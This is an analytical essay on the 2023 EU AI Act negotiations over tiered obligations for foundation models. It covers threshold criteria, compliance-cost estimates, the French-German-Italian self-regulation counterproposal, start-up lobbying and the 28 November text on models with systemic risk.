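Accounts differ on how definite the thresholds were. IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria* refers to four preliminary criteria "containing firm thresholds", while DLA Piper reports that the Commission would set the method for assessing the thresholds and adjust them as technology developed. Neither account gives figures. Both could be right if the co-rapporteurs wanted the criteria written into the Act and left the Commission to decide how to measure them and when to update them. Either way, the Commission would have kept much of the technical work that Spain had assigned to it.

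The list looks more varied than it is, because a language model's parameters and training data largely determine its training compute. The first three criteria can still give different answers. Consider two models, with thresholds invented for the example:

| | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Over 100 billion parameters? | Over 1 trillion tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 billion | 2 trillion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | No | Yes |
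| Model B | 200 billion | 0.5 trillion | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | Yes | No |

The two models took the same amount of computing to train. Both would be high-impact if passing either the parameter or the data threshold were enough, and neither would be if a model had to pass both. Only Model B would qualify under a test based on parameters alone, though it may well be the weaker model. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* cites research showing that smaller models trained on more and better data can outperform larger ones. A developer could also have adjusted its design to stay just under a parameter threshold without losing much performance.

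Benchmarks avoid this problem because they measure what a model does, and Google had wanted the tier to depend on such evaluations. But a model can do well on some measures and badly on others, so the Commission would have had to decide which ones counted and how to weigh them. HELM, a Stanford framework for evaluating language models, uses seven kinds of measurement, including accuracy, robustness, bias and efficiency. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* also notes that such testing is costly and depends on access to data.

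The four criteria describe how a company built a model and how well it performs, not its impact, so a model with hardly any users could have counted as "high-impact". Stanford CRFM argued in December that governments should scrutinise models because of their demonstrated effect on society, and suggested counting paying customers, applications built on the model, the users of those applications, or queries. It conceded that the number of paying customers was the only one of these figures that every provider should already know. Some of the other counts would have required providers of high-risk systems to declare which foundation model they used, as the October note had proposed.

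Like Spain, Stanford CRFM wanted the AI Office to set the threshold, which the Office could then change quickly. The Act itself would establish impact as the basis. But measures of demonstrated impact, like October's count of high-risk applications, cannot trigger duties that apply before a model's first release. Under the co-rapporteurs' criteria, a company could at least have known in advance that it needed to arrange red-teaming.

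DLA Piper says members of Parliament especially wanted stricter rules for influential models from companies outside Europe, though none of the criteria refers to a company's origin. The co-rapporteurs and the presidency now both wanted to separate high-impact models from others, and disagreed mainly about how to define them. The talks on foundation models broke down on 10 November, two days after the co-rapporteurs circulated their reply.

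## Proportionality and small companies in the argument over tiers

Supporters of tiers argued mainly from proportionality, the principle that a law should burden companies no more than its aims require. They often said tiers would protect small companies, but opponents also claimed to be protecting small companies. The term covered two groups with different interests. A few start-ups, such as Germany's Aleph Alpha, train their own foundation models, so rules on models add to their costs. Many more small firms build products on other companies' models, and the same rules can protect them.

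### The case for lighter duties on most developers

The argument is older than the Spanish drafts. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, made it soon after Parliament's vote of June 2023, in an article for the OECD's AI policy site (Zenner, 2023, *A law for foundation models*). A shorter version appears in Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, thanks Zenner for feedback and uses some of the same examples, so these are not really two independent analyses. The reasoning goes like this:

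1. The developers of the most important models tend to be larger, so they can better afford to comply.
2. A failure in a widely used model does far more damage than a failure in a small firm's model with few customers.
3. Putting every duty on every developer would therefore burden small firms heavily and make the public only slightly safer.

Bruegel said that uniform duties could entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which already had a considerable lead. Zenner put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million and expected rivals to struggle to catch up even without new rules.

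Both wanted the Commission to designate "systemic" foundation models, much as it designates very large platforms under the Digital Services Act. Bruegel suggested looking first at a model's data sources, computing resources and funding, which a developer knows before release, and later at its downloads and revenues. It thought the early measures would "presumably" track both a model's future importance and its developer's ability to pay. Bruegel offered no data to support that assumption, on which the case for tiers depends heavily.

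Zenner would have required developers of other models to do little more than share information with their customers. Bruegel wanted every developer to identify risks, test and document, because a small firm's model can still end up in a high-risk product. Its requirements would have been less rigorous for the lowest tier. Spain's October baseline, which required documentation and benchmark tests, fell between the two proposals.

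The Future Society, a non-profit, published *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* on 27 September 2023, a few days before the Commission raised the idea of tiers in Strasbourg. The paper proposes three tiers based on risk rather than company size. The lightest duties would fall on more than 400 providers of generative AI systems, heavier ones on about 14 providers of "Type-I" GPAI models, and the full list on about ten providers of cutting-edge "Type-II" models. Six companies made both types of model, so there were about 18 model developers in all. The tiers depend on how general a model's capabilities are, with training compute as a stand-in until better measures exist. Most small firms would have light duties under this scheme, but only because few of them make cutting-edge models, and a small firm that did make one would face the full list.

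Proportionality can also justify stricter rules. Bas (2023), in *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, argued that lawmakers could demand more of the upper tier if it covered only a few developers. Bas proposed compulsory testing led by independent auditors and an initial threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which seven models exceeded at the time.

The comparison with the Digital Services Act supports making duties grow with reach, but it helps less in deciding where to draw the line. A platform can count its own users, whereas people mostly encounter a foundation model inside another company's product. CCIA Europe, a trade association for computer, communications and internet companies, drew a warning from the same law in *Asymmetric Regulation of Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* (2023). It wrote to the negotiators on 19 October that several governments now regretted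 that the platform law's upper tier had missed some risky services. Negotiators had debated that line for 18 months, while the AI Act's negotiators had only weeks. This is a good reason to keep a solid baseline and let regulators add models below the threshold, as the October note did, but a weaker reason to have no upper tier.

### Firms that build on other companies' models

Zenner's second argument concerned the customers of foundation model developers. The Commission's original proposal would have left the duties with whichever firm built a high-risk product on a model. Zenner pointed out that such a firm could be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for flaws in training data it could not inspect.

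Testing the model once could also save a lot of duplicated work. If 1,000 companies built on the same model and each had to spend €20,000 to check it for a certain kind of bias, they would spend €20 million in total, mostly on repeating each other's tests. The Future Society later estimated that a compulsory outside evaluation of a model like GPT-4 would cost its developer about €161,000. The saving would be smaller in practice, because a company that sorts job applications would still have to test how the model handles them, but it would start out knowing more about the model.

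The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, took up this argument. In European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators*, an earlier statement, it explained that such firms usually lack the money and technical resources to train large models and so reach them through APIs. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, which it released just before the trilogue of 6 December 2023, combines two demands:

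- start-ups and medium-sized companies that develop foundation models should face few rules;
- large, dominant developers should have to pass a third-party conformity assessment, so that they cannot shift the work of compliance to their customers.

The alliance's president, Oliver Grün, said that lawmakers should regulate foundation models only "if they dominate the market". The alliance wanted to identify those models by thresholds for computing power, end users and business users. The presidency had used all three in October but applied the user counts to products, not models. Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes* (2023) quotes another statement, in which the alliance called for compliance "at the source", where it thought most of the risks arise.

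The two demands partly conflict. A small firm that builds on a start-up's model cannot inspect the training data any more than one that builds on GPT-4 can, and it gets almost no protection if the start-up has almost no duties. The downstream argument therefore strongly supports duties on models, but it supports tiers only to the extent that most firms build on the same few models. It also supports a baseline with enough documentation to be useful to the customers of smaller developers.

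An open letter in support of the Spanish approach made the downstream argument more strongly. The press was covering it by 29 November, according to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023). Marcus quotes the letter at length in *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* and names the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the signatories. *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*, on the website of the Open Markets Institute, another signatory, calls the presidency's proposal "a balanced approach" that refined Parliament's position.

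The signatories argued that one flawed model could become a single point of failure for thousands of products whose makers could not fix the model. Without rules on models, European companies using them would become "liability magnets". The rules for high-impact models would cover fewer than 20 developers worldwide, each capitalised at more than $100 million, compared with thousands of potential deployers in the EU.

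The low number of developers is plausible and close to The Future Society's count. The $100 million figure is less reassuring than it seems. The Future Society estimated that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP required an investment of about €61 million, so a company with $100 million would have had to commit more than half of it to one such model. A company of that size is a well-funded start-up rather than a technology giant, so the upper tier could have included some of the young European companies that tiers were supposed to spare.

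### What compliance would cost

Most of the debate about burdens included no figures, but The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (December 2023) estimates what a developer would pay to comply with Parliament's Article 28b, the most demanding text then under discussion. It compares this cost with the investment needed to build the model.

The estimate has three parts. For internal evaluations, it assumes five additional staff for three months on San Francisco salaries, and longer for larger models. For external evaluations, it assumes outside experts at $3,000 a day, with a growing chance that a model fails and needs a second round. Documentation and quality management come to a flat €360,000 for a model of any size. Adding the parts together gives these totals:

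| Training compute | Investment in the model | Cost of compliance | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | €457 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The Future Society concluded that the costs were negligible and that the EU could safely impose stricter rules on models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP than the negotiators were considering. It called its calculations back-of-the-envelope because there were no technical standards for Article 28b and few data points.

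The analysis understates the relative burden of compliance on smaller developers because it assumes the same labour bill of €41 million for every model, based on half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. For a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, this is about two-thirds of the investment. A start-up that spent only €5 million on staff would have invested about €24 million, and compliance would cost about 3.4% of that. This is still bearable, and the cost would be lower at European salaries, which are usually well below those in San Francisco.

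The same figures support the proportionality argument for smaller models, though The Future Society made no estimates for them. From the top row of the table to the bottom, the investment grows 33-fold while the cost of compliance less than doubles, because so much of it is fixed. If hardware and energy costs keep falling in proportion to compute, they would be about €1.9 million for a model trained with 10²³ FLOP. The flat €360,000 for paperwork and quality management would add nearly a fifth to that. Uniform duties could therefore be a significant burden for a company with a much smaller model, even though they would hardly affect OpenAI.

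Fixed costs are an even heavier burden for companies that only adjust an existing model, which usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. Stability AI, the start-up behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, complained in *Grassroots innovation in open models* that Parliament's text treated such "fine-tuned" versions exactly like powerful new models. The company thought the duties might be feasible for a large developer with a well-resourced compliance department.

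### Small developers and influential models

The weakest step in the case for tiers is the assumption that small developers make models with little impact. In *Drawing Lines*, a Stanford CRFM essay of 18 November 2023, Bommasani "firmly" rejected developer size as a basis for tiers. Start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic had built many of the most influential models. A rule based on headcount could have missed these start-ups and covered large companies that used foundation models for narrow purposes in a small part of their business.

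This does not count directly against the Spanish drafts, because none of them sorted companies by size. But it shows that "small" poorly describes the companies that would benefit. OpenAI had few employees for its influence, but it was not short of money. According to figures The Future Society cites, it spent about $89 million on staff in 2022 and more than $400 million on computing and data. OpenAI therefore fits the first step of the argument if that step is about resources rather than headcount.

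Models that are cheap to build and still do harm are a more serious problem. Bommasani points to Stable Diffusion, which people have used to make pornographic images, and notes that leading image models need much less compute than leading language models. A threshold that selected only the top language models would probably miss every image model. Bas, who favoured a compute threshold, gave other examples, including drug discovery models, which people could misuse, and AI-powered malware.

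CCIA Europe therefore had a point when it wrote that "a small company can cause huge damage". It added that larger companies have built-in incentives to be careful, but its letter gave no evidence for this. Larger companies do have more reputation to lose, but they also compete to release their models first. CCIA Europe wanted the Act to regulate uses, with some sharing of information along the supply chain. This would not have solved the problem of Stable Diffusion either, because making pornographic images of people was not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

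The Mozilla Foundation proposed tiers with exceptions for hard cases. A small company or research non-profit that released an advanced open-source language model could apply for a waiver from certain duties. Mozilla argued that outsiders can examine such a model more easily, and that its developer may be unable to bear the same burden as the industry's largest companies. A waiver would ease that burden, but it would not make a dangerous model safer, and someone would still have to pay for the tests. The October note included no fund to help poorer developers with testing.

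### The European AI Forum's open and closed models

On the day of the October trilogue, the European AI Forum, a non-profit that represents Europe's AI companies, issued a statement with Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic, three of the European companies that tiers were supposed to help. They did not oppose tiers, but they disliked Spain's version.

Some of the signatories' complaints concerned the baseline. The presidency had not explained in detail what documentation, internal red-teaming and benchmark tests would involve, or said how it would protect business secrets after a model's release. The signatories expected the additional requirements to raise operating costs significantly and delay products, but they gave no figures. Their worry about vagueness was reasonable, since a company without a legal department cannot easily tell the minimum it must do to comply with an unclear rule.

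They also rejected the FLOP threshold, partly because of a mistake. The statement describes the measure as floating-point operations *per second*, which is a computer's speed, but the October note used the total number of operations in training. Speed would indeed be a useless test, because a developer could stay below the limit by training the same model on a slower cluster. The statement also associates training with CPUs, a computer's general-purpose processors, although developers train large models mainly on GPUs and similar specialised chips.

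The signatories also claimed that compute does not correlate with a model's capabilities, which is too strong. Bas cites research that found a strong correlation between training compute and performance, and Bommasani accepts that compute reliably forecasts how well a language model predicts the next word. The signatories' claim that compute does not indicate risk is more defensible, since Bommasani found no demonstration that compute predicts the results of risk evaluations.

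In place of compute, the European AI Forum and its partners proposed to divide models by openness:

- Every developer would document the model, its data, its risks, its evaluations and the training process, and carry out internal red-teaming.
- A developer that published the model, the documentation on risk and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties.
- A developer that kept these closed would need external red-teaming before release, a system for managing risks, and independent audits afterwards.

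This baseline looks at least as demanding as the one the signatories had just criticised. It covers environmental impact, the people whose feedback helped adapt the model, the training code, and records of training progress. The upper tier would no longer depend on size. A start-up selling access to a modest closed model would face audits, while a large company could avoid them by publishing its most powerful model. Aleph Alpha, which had scored below 25% in Stanford's June 2023 assessment, would have had to disclose much more to qualify as open.

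Openness lets outside researchers find faults, but it can also make those faults harder to correct. Bas argued that testing matters especially for powerful open models, because a developer cannot control how people use a model once they have downloaded it. The Forum's plan would have removed compulsory outside testing for those models.

### Stanford's attempt to price the baseline

On 1 December, Stanford CRFM published a two-tier proposal, which it described as a possible compromise rather than its ideal law. Every commercial or well-resourced developer would register its models and publish a transparency report. Very low-resource developers, such as students, hobbyists and non-commercial academic groups, could receive exemptions, but the proposal does not spell these out.

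High-impact models would also need stronger cybersecurity, data governance and energy efficiency, along with safeguards against unlawful output, internal red-teaming, external audits and reports of harmful incidents. Stanford CRFM could not confidently estimate the cost of these duties, but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building and running such a model.

It did try to price the baseline, in words and not in euros. For each item in the transparency report, it judged how much work a developer would have to add to what it probably did already. It rated 13 of the 16 items as "minimal cost". These include the model's name, size, permitted uses and benchmark results, as well as the compute used to train it, which a company needs to know to set its prices. Three items had "some cost":

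- the sources of the training data, because disclosing them might expose the company to legal claims;
- a summary of that data, although better tools would probably make this cheaper;
- the model's foreseeable risks and what the developer had done about each.

Stanford CRFM challenged developers who called compliance expensive to name the especially onerous items. That was fair, since companies have an interest in exaggerating the cost of regulation. But its own cost assessment covers only the technical work of finding the information and leaves out legal staff. Stanford CRFM also warned that the true cost would depend on how regulators interpreted each duty. For a small company, legal advice, particularly on training data, may well be the largest expense. The assessment makes it hard to believe that a transparency baseline would ruin any company, but it does not show that the baseline would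 be cheap.

### Objections to any upper tier

The trade association DigitalEurope and national industry groups, 33 signatories in all, published a joint statement on 23 November (DigitalEurope, 2023, *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance*). They asked the EU not to regulate new European developers "out of existence before they get a chance to scale". They wanted only transparency standards for foundation models and wrote that the concept of "very capable" or "high-impact" models "cannot be measured and is not future proof".

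Their most striking figure, from a study for the Commission, was that a company with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to bring a single AI product to market under the Act. The study's figure is for AI products, not foundation models. Much of that money could go on a quality management system, which The Future Society, drawing on the Commission's impact assessment, estimates would cost about €330,000. Spain's baseline did not require such a system. The figure is therefore a reason to worry about the rules for high-risk products, but not evidence against tiers for models.

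The objection about measurement is stronger, at least against the November draft, which left "high-impact" undefined. But developers can measure training compute, and uncertainty about where to draw a line does not justify treating every model leniently. Parliament had responded to much the same uncertainty by putting strict duties on all models.

Other industry groups made similar complaints. Six technology associations objected in a statement, DOT Europe's *AI Act* (2023), that the criteria for the upper tier had no clear link to risk. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the German and French employers' associations, BDI and MEDEF, also opposed the two-tier approach. Somewhat fewer people had reached these conclusions independently than the number of statements suggests. Several sentences in a joint industry letter, *Europe needs proportionate regulation to be a leader in AI research*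 (2023), match Google's October paper almost word for word, including the warning that external testing regardless of risk "will result in an unworkable framework".

CCIA Europe raised a different problem, which would affect small companies as they grew. It called the upper tier a "glass ceiling" and a "penalty for success", because a company close to the threshold might hold back to avoid the extra duties. The seriousness of this problem depends on the threshold. The Future Society's figures put internal and external evaluations of a 10²⁴ FLOP model at about €464,000, which is unlikely to deter a company investing tens of millions. At 10²¹ FLOP, the lowest threshold under discussion, the same scaling method puts hardware and energy at only about €19,000. Even if evaluating such a small model cost a tenth of €464,000, that would be more than twice the cost of hardware and energy.

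## The French, German and Italian counterproposal

By early November 2023, the Spanish presidency and Parliament's negotiators agreed that the most powerful models needed stricter rules, but were arguing about who should define them. The member states had not agreed to any of this, and when Spain gave them a legal text, the three largest, Germany, France and Italy, rejected it.

At the Telecom Working Party on Thursday 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models, including both the baseline and upper tiers. Council and Parliament officials held a technical session the next day, and Parliament's side left early. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, describes a walkout after the talks reached deadlock.

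Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports that the three governments had been distancing themselves from the Spanish approach for weeks, so its description of their position as a "U-turn" is probably too strong. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes a meeting in October between officials of the three countries and technology companies, after which Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

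### Why Spain could not outvote them

The Council adopts a law like the AI Act by *qualified majority*. At least 55% of the member states (15 of the 27) must vote in favour, and together they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because both thresholds are shares of the whole EU.

In 2023 the EU had about 448 million people, of whom 84 million lived in Germany, 68 million in France and 59 million in Italy. Together, the three countries had 47% of the population. If all 24 other governments had supported Spain's proposal, they would have represented 53%, well short of the Council's 65% population threshold for a qualified majority.

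However, the EU treaties also require a blocking minority to include at least four countries, so that a few large ones cannot stop a law by themselves. If only three oppose it, the majority counts as reached whatever their population. France, Germany and Italy therefore needed one partner, but it could be as small as Malta, with about half a million people. The table shows how much harder blocking became if the group shrank:

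| Governments opposed | Population | Share of EU | What they still needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France and Italy | 211 million | 47% | One more country of any size |
| Germany and France | 152 million | 34% | At least two more, with about 5 million people |
| France and Italy | 127 million | 28% | At least two more, with about 30 million people |
| France alone | 68 million | 15% | At least three more, with about 89 million people |

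There was probably a fourth opponent. Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* mentions "several Member States" against the tiers but names only France and Germany. On 21 November, Table.Media expected that a text with statutory rules for foundation models would not get a qualified majority.

### The objections to tiers

The opponents reportedly called the tiers a "regulation in the regulation", meaning a separate regime inside the Act, and this description was accurate. The October note from the Council of the European Union (2023) called for "a new system of oversight and enforcement" for models, and Akin reported that the November draft made some of the Commission's powers exclusive. A company that trained a model and also sold a recruitment tool built on it would have answered to the Commission for the model and to a national authority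 for the tool. But if national authorities had supervised models too, up to 27 of them could have examined the same model. The three governments later also proposed a separate regime for models, with its own code and supervisory body but far weaker powers.

France, Germany and Italy also argued that the tiers endangered innovation. This argument is hard to defend for the baseline requirements, which were mostly documentation and standard tests. It is stronger for the upper tier in the November draft, because the Commission could have taken 18 months to define it. The October note had at least tied that tier to the best models expected in 2024 and 2025. Under the November draft, a start-up raising money for a model it hoped to release in 2025 could not have told investors whether it would face outside audits. This uncertainty is a better reason to write the criteria into the law, as Parliament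 wanted, than to abolish the tier.

Euronews reports a different economic argument. The three governments thought that exempting smaller European developers could backfire because customers might trust them less, so rules on conduct and transparency should apply to all developers. (Euronews also says that Parliament had proposed in June to bind only the major providers, but Parliament's Article 28b applied to all providers.) Some business customers may well prefer a supplier that has passed an audit. But a small developer could meet the stricter standard voluntarily, and the baseline duties in the Spanish drafts would still have applied to it.

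The remaining objection was that tiers departed from the Act's risk-based approach. If "risk-based" means that duties depend on what people use AI for, as in the Commission's 2021 proposal, the objection is correct, because a compute threshold applies before anyone has chosen a use. But the Council had already loosened that principle in its Article 4b, which attached duties to a general-purpose system's *possible* high-risk uses. If "risk-based" means that duties should grow with the harm a product could do, tiers fit the approach better than Parliament's uniform rules did, provided the threshold tracks that harm. Spain had not shown that a compute threshold does so. The presidency tried to keep use-based rules for general-purpose systems alongside the new ones, in a section of the October note on "avoiding loopholes in the risk-based approach".

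### "Mandatory self-regulation"

On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy set out an alternative in a non-paper of about two pages, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models" and that the Act should regulate "the application of AI and not the technology as such".

France, Germany and Italy wanted binding rules for general-purpose AI systems, with European standards to fill in the technical detail. For the models inside these products, they rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. The codes could follow the principles the G7 had worked out in its Hiroshima process on advanced AI, and Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for systems outside the high-risk list.

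The mandatory part was a *model card*, a short document describing a model, which the developer would have to write and make available for each foundation model. It would explain how the model works and what it can and cannot do. The non-paper gives examples from industry practice:

- the number of parameters;
- the intended use and potential limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming to assess security.

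The disclosures in the counterproposal overlap heavily with Spain's October baseline, which also covered documentation and red-teaming results. The three governments added the parameter count, which Spain had not specifically requested in its October note and which some developers kept secret. But they left out the summary of training content that Spain wanted for copyright holders, and the right of companies building on a model to test it.

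It is unclear whether even the model cards were compulsory. The non-paper requires one for "each foundation model", whereas Euronews describes voluntary commitments that would bind the companies that signed up to them. If every model needed a card, a small developer would have had the same duty as OpenAI, as under Parliament's text, but that duty was slight.

The plan differed most from Spain's in enforcement. If a developer's model card omitted a bias that its own tests had found, a customer who discovered the omission could report the developer to an "AI governance body", which might also check model cards and help write guidelines. The body would make the suspected violation public, but the developer would not be fined. If the body kept receiving reports of uncorrected breaches over an observation period of unstated length, the EU could consider sanctions after analysing the failures and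 carrying out an impact assessment. Sanctions could have taken years if they had required an amendment to the Act, which was already in its third year of negotiation. Under the November draft, by contrast, the Commission could have audited the model and fined an uncooperative provider.

Bareis dismissed the plan as a declaration of lofty principles with "no external check" on whether companies followed them. That overstates the case, because the governance body could have checked the model cards, and bad publicity can hurt a company that sells to other businesses. Bareis also asked how a rule can be mandatory without any means of enforcing it, which is harder to answer. The non-paper would have required developers to publish a model card, but it gave no one the power to make them fix the problems the card disclosed.

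Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters that Europe needed "to regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top level. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in the economy ministry, was more cautious and spoke of balancing opportunities against risks in an area the law had not yet defined.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Much of the press coverage traced the French and German positions to two start-ups that trained their own models, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels in the summer of 2023 and put Cédric O in charge of its EU relations. O had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. The article says he played a key role in turning the French government against rules for foundation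 models. French senator Catherine Morin-Desailly made a similar accusation during questions to the government, according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

Corporate Europe Observatory describes the companies' access to policymakers. Mistral, then a firm of 22 people, met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after its founding. President Macron invited it to dinner with Dust, another French start-up, whose founder later boasted of saying something one week and seeing France's leaders make an announcement based on it the next. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, Aleph Alpha argued for regulating applications, not the models themselves.

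The companies said much the same in public. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, told a conference in October that a model was "almost as a programming language", and that the developers who use it should make their applications safe (Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023)). In a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on 16 November, Mensch wrote, "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage" (Willison (2023)). He added that nobody regulates the programming language C, even though people can write malware in it.

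The comparison with C is weak. A program in C does what its author wrote, whereas a language model has tendencies and biases from its training that the company building on it did not choose and often cannot see. Mensch's engine comparison is also weak, because EU law requires manufacturers to get approval for the exhaust emissions of some engines, such as those for construction machinery, before anyone installs them. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* called the argument that no other product faces rules at the model level "unconvincing", and noted that companies such as OpenAI charge for access to their models.

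O defended the position under oath in May 2026, before a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles et les vulnérabilités systémiques* (2026) describes O as a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral who advised it on public affairs until February 2024. O said that Mistral had expressed scepticism at the time about regulating the technology itself. A compute threshold made no sense to O because it treated a model for studying clouds the same as one for recommending cat videos. O would, however, have accepted strict duties for companies in risky fields or with very many users. Spain's October note had covered the second case with its category of GPAI systems used at scale.

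Corporate Europe Observatory accuses O of changing sides, quoting his call for "more regulation" in 2022, when he was still in government. O told the inquiry that his views had not changed at all, and that the provisions he objected to only appeared in September 2023. That date is about right for the tiers but wrong for rules on foundation models in general, which Parliament had adopted in June.

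All this is good evidence that the companies had access to the governments and that both used the same argument, but weaker evidence that the companies caused the governments' position. The Commission's original proposal was already based on regulating uses of AI, Germany's and France's main industry associations had publicly opposed the two-tier approach by 17 November, and Google had warned against a multi-tier framework in October. Aleph Alpha's position was also less consistent than its lobbying papers suggest, because its joint statement with the European AI Forum on 24 October had accepted external red-teaming for closed models.

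In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. According to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*, the two companies were negotiating while Mistral lobbied on the Act. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The overlap is a fair reason to question a campaign for European independence, but it does not show that Microsoft directed the campaign.

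Mensch later called the final Act "perfectly manageable", and Aleph Alpha's Jonas Andrulis thought it "fine" after late improvements. By March 2025 Mensch considered the Act premature and too focused on technology, but workable (Bertuzzi, 2025). Since the final Act kept an upper tier, these remarks are evidence against the idea that tiers as such would have ruined European developers. They are weaker evidence about the effects of the stricter versions that the two companies had lobbied against.

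### Who would carry the burden

Critics of the non-paper focused on its effect on firms that build on other companies' models. Bareis wrote that the plan would shift "all compliance and liability costs" from the biggest AI companies to thousands of businesses and public agencies. An article in Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for constitutional lawyers, based the same objection on a standard principle from the economics of law, that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost.

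Some model developers would still have faced binding rules under the counterproposal, because the three governments wanted such rules for general-purpose systems. OpenAI, for example, sold ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, as well as the model behind it. The shift of obligations from model developers to other companies would have been greatest where a developer released only a model and left others to make the products, as Mistral did with its first release.

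### Parliament's answer

Parliament's negotiators had anticipated the problem. On 15 November Brando Benifei suggested that removing foundation models from the text, and leaving them to a future AI body and implementing acts, might break the deadlock, but added that "delegating is not the desired scenario". A Parliament official later called the non-paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

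Spain was more accommodating. Carme Artigas, its state secretary for AI, said negotiators should be open to changing the rules as long as they kept the transparency requirements (IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations around foundational models continue* (2023)). At a technical meeting on 27 November, the presidency told Parliament it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament would accept a code only alongside binding duties. Every developer would have to supply basic technical information. Models that posed systemic risks would also need cybersecurity, evaluation and testing, and measures to limit their environmental impact. The AI Office could examine the documentation and evaluate the models itself. Parliament offered to let regulators update the criteria for deciding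 which models faced the stricter duties, and to exempt models used in fundamental research. The meeting ended without progress.

The next day the presidency sent the governments a new text that offered codes of practice but kept an upper tier (Council of the EU document 16097/23). When the ambassadors discussed foundation models on a Friday before the December trilogue, France still held out for "regulated self-regulation", while other countries were somewhat more flexible, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. Their flexibility mattered for the vote because France without Germany and Italy fell far short of a blocking minority.

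## The 28 November text on models "with systemic risk"

The text the presidency sent the ambassadors on 28 November 2023 grew out of a Commission draft. On 19 November, the day after the French, German and Italian paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that kept two tiers but weakened the duties. According to Kohn and van Neerven, providers would document every model in a model card, and models with systemic risk, which regulators would at first identify by computing power, would face additional monitoring. The Commission would also draw up non-binding codes of practice. The compromise mentioned no sanctions. Negotiators from the three institutions discussed it on 21 November without agreeing, but it became the basis for further talks.

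Spain's version, Annex I of Council document 16097/23, stayed close to the Commission's compromise. It repeats almost word for word the definition of a GPAI model that DLA Piper quotes from that compromise. A later version dated 6 December, the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), has the same title and lettered articles as Annex I, and marks its changes against "Commission compromise proposal v2". The Commission therefore probably wrote most of the wording, which the presidency adapted after consulting the governments. According to the Council of the EU's note of 24 November, those consultations ran from 9 to 23 November, partly through questionnaires.

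The presidency argued that replacing "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" made the approach technology-neutral. The rules still applied to models, though France, Germany and Italy had wanted the Act to regulate applications and not technology. The new term brought the text closer to the Council's own vocabulary, which had included "general purpose AI systems" since 2022.

The definition also changed to cover any model that could competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks, "including when trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale". (In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word.) Size was no longer a condition, so a small but versatile model would count. The definition excluded research, development and prototyping before release.

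### Three routes into the upper tier

Article A of the annex set out three ways for a model to become a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk":

1. The model has "high-impact capabilities", judged with technical tools such as benchmarks. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP.
2. The model has a significant impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The law presumes this once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.
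3. The AI Office decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning from the scientific panel.

The draft has no "or" between the three criteria, but a provider had to notify the Commission if its model met either of the first two, so meeting one was presumably enough.

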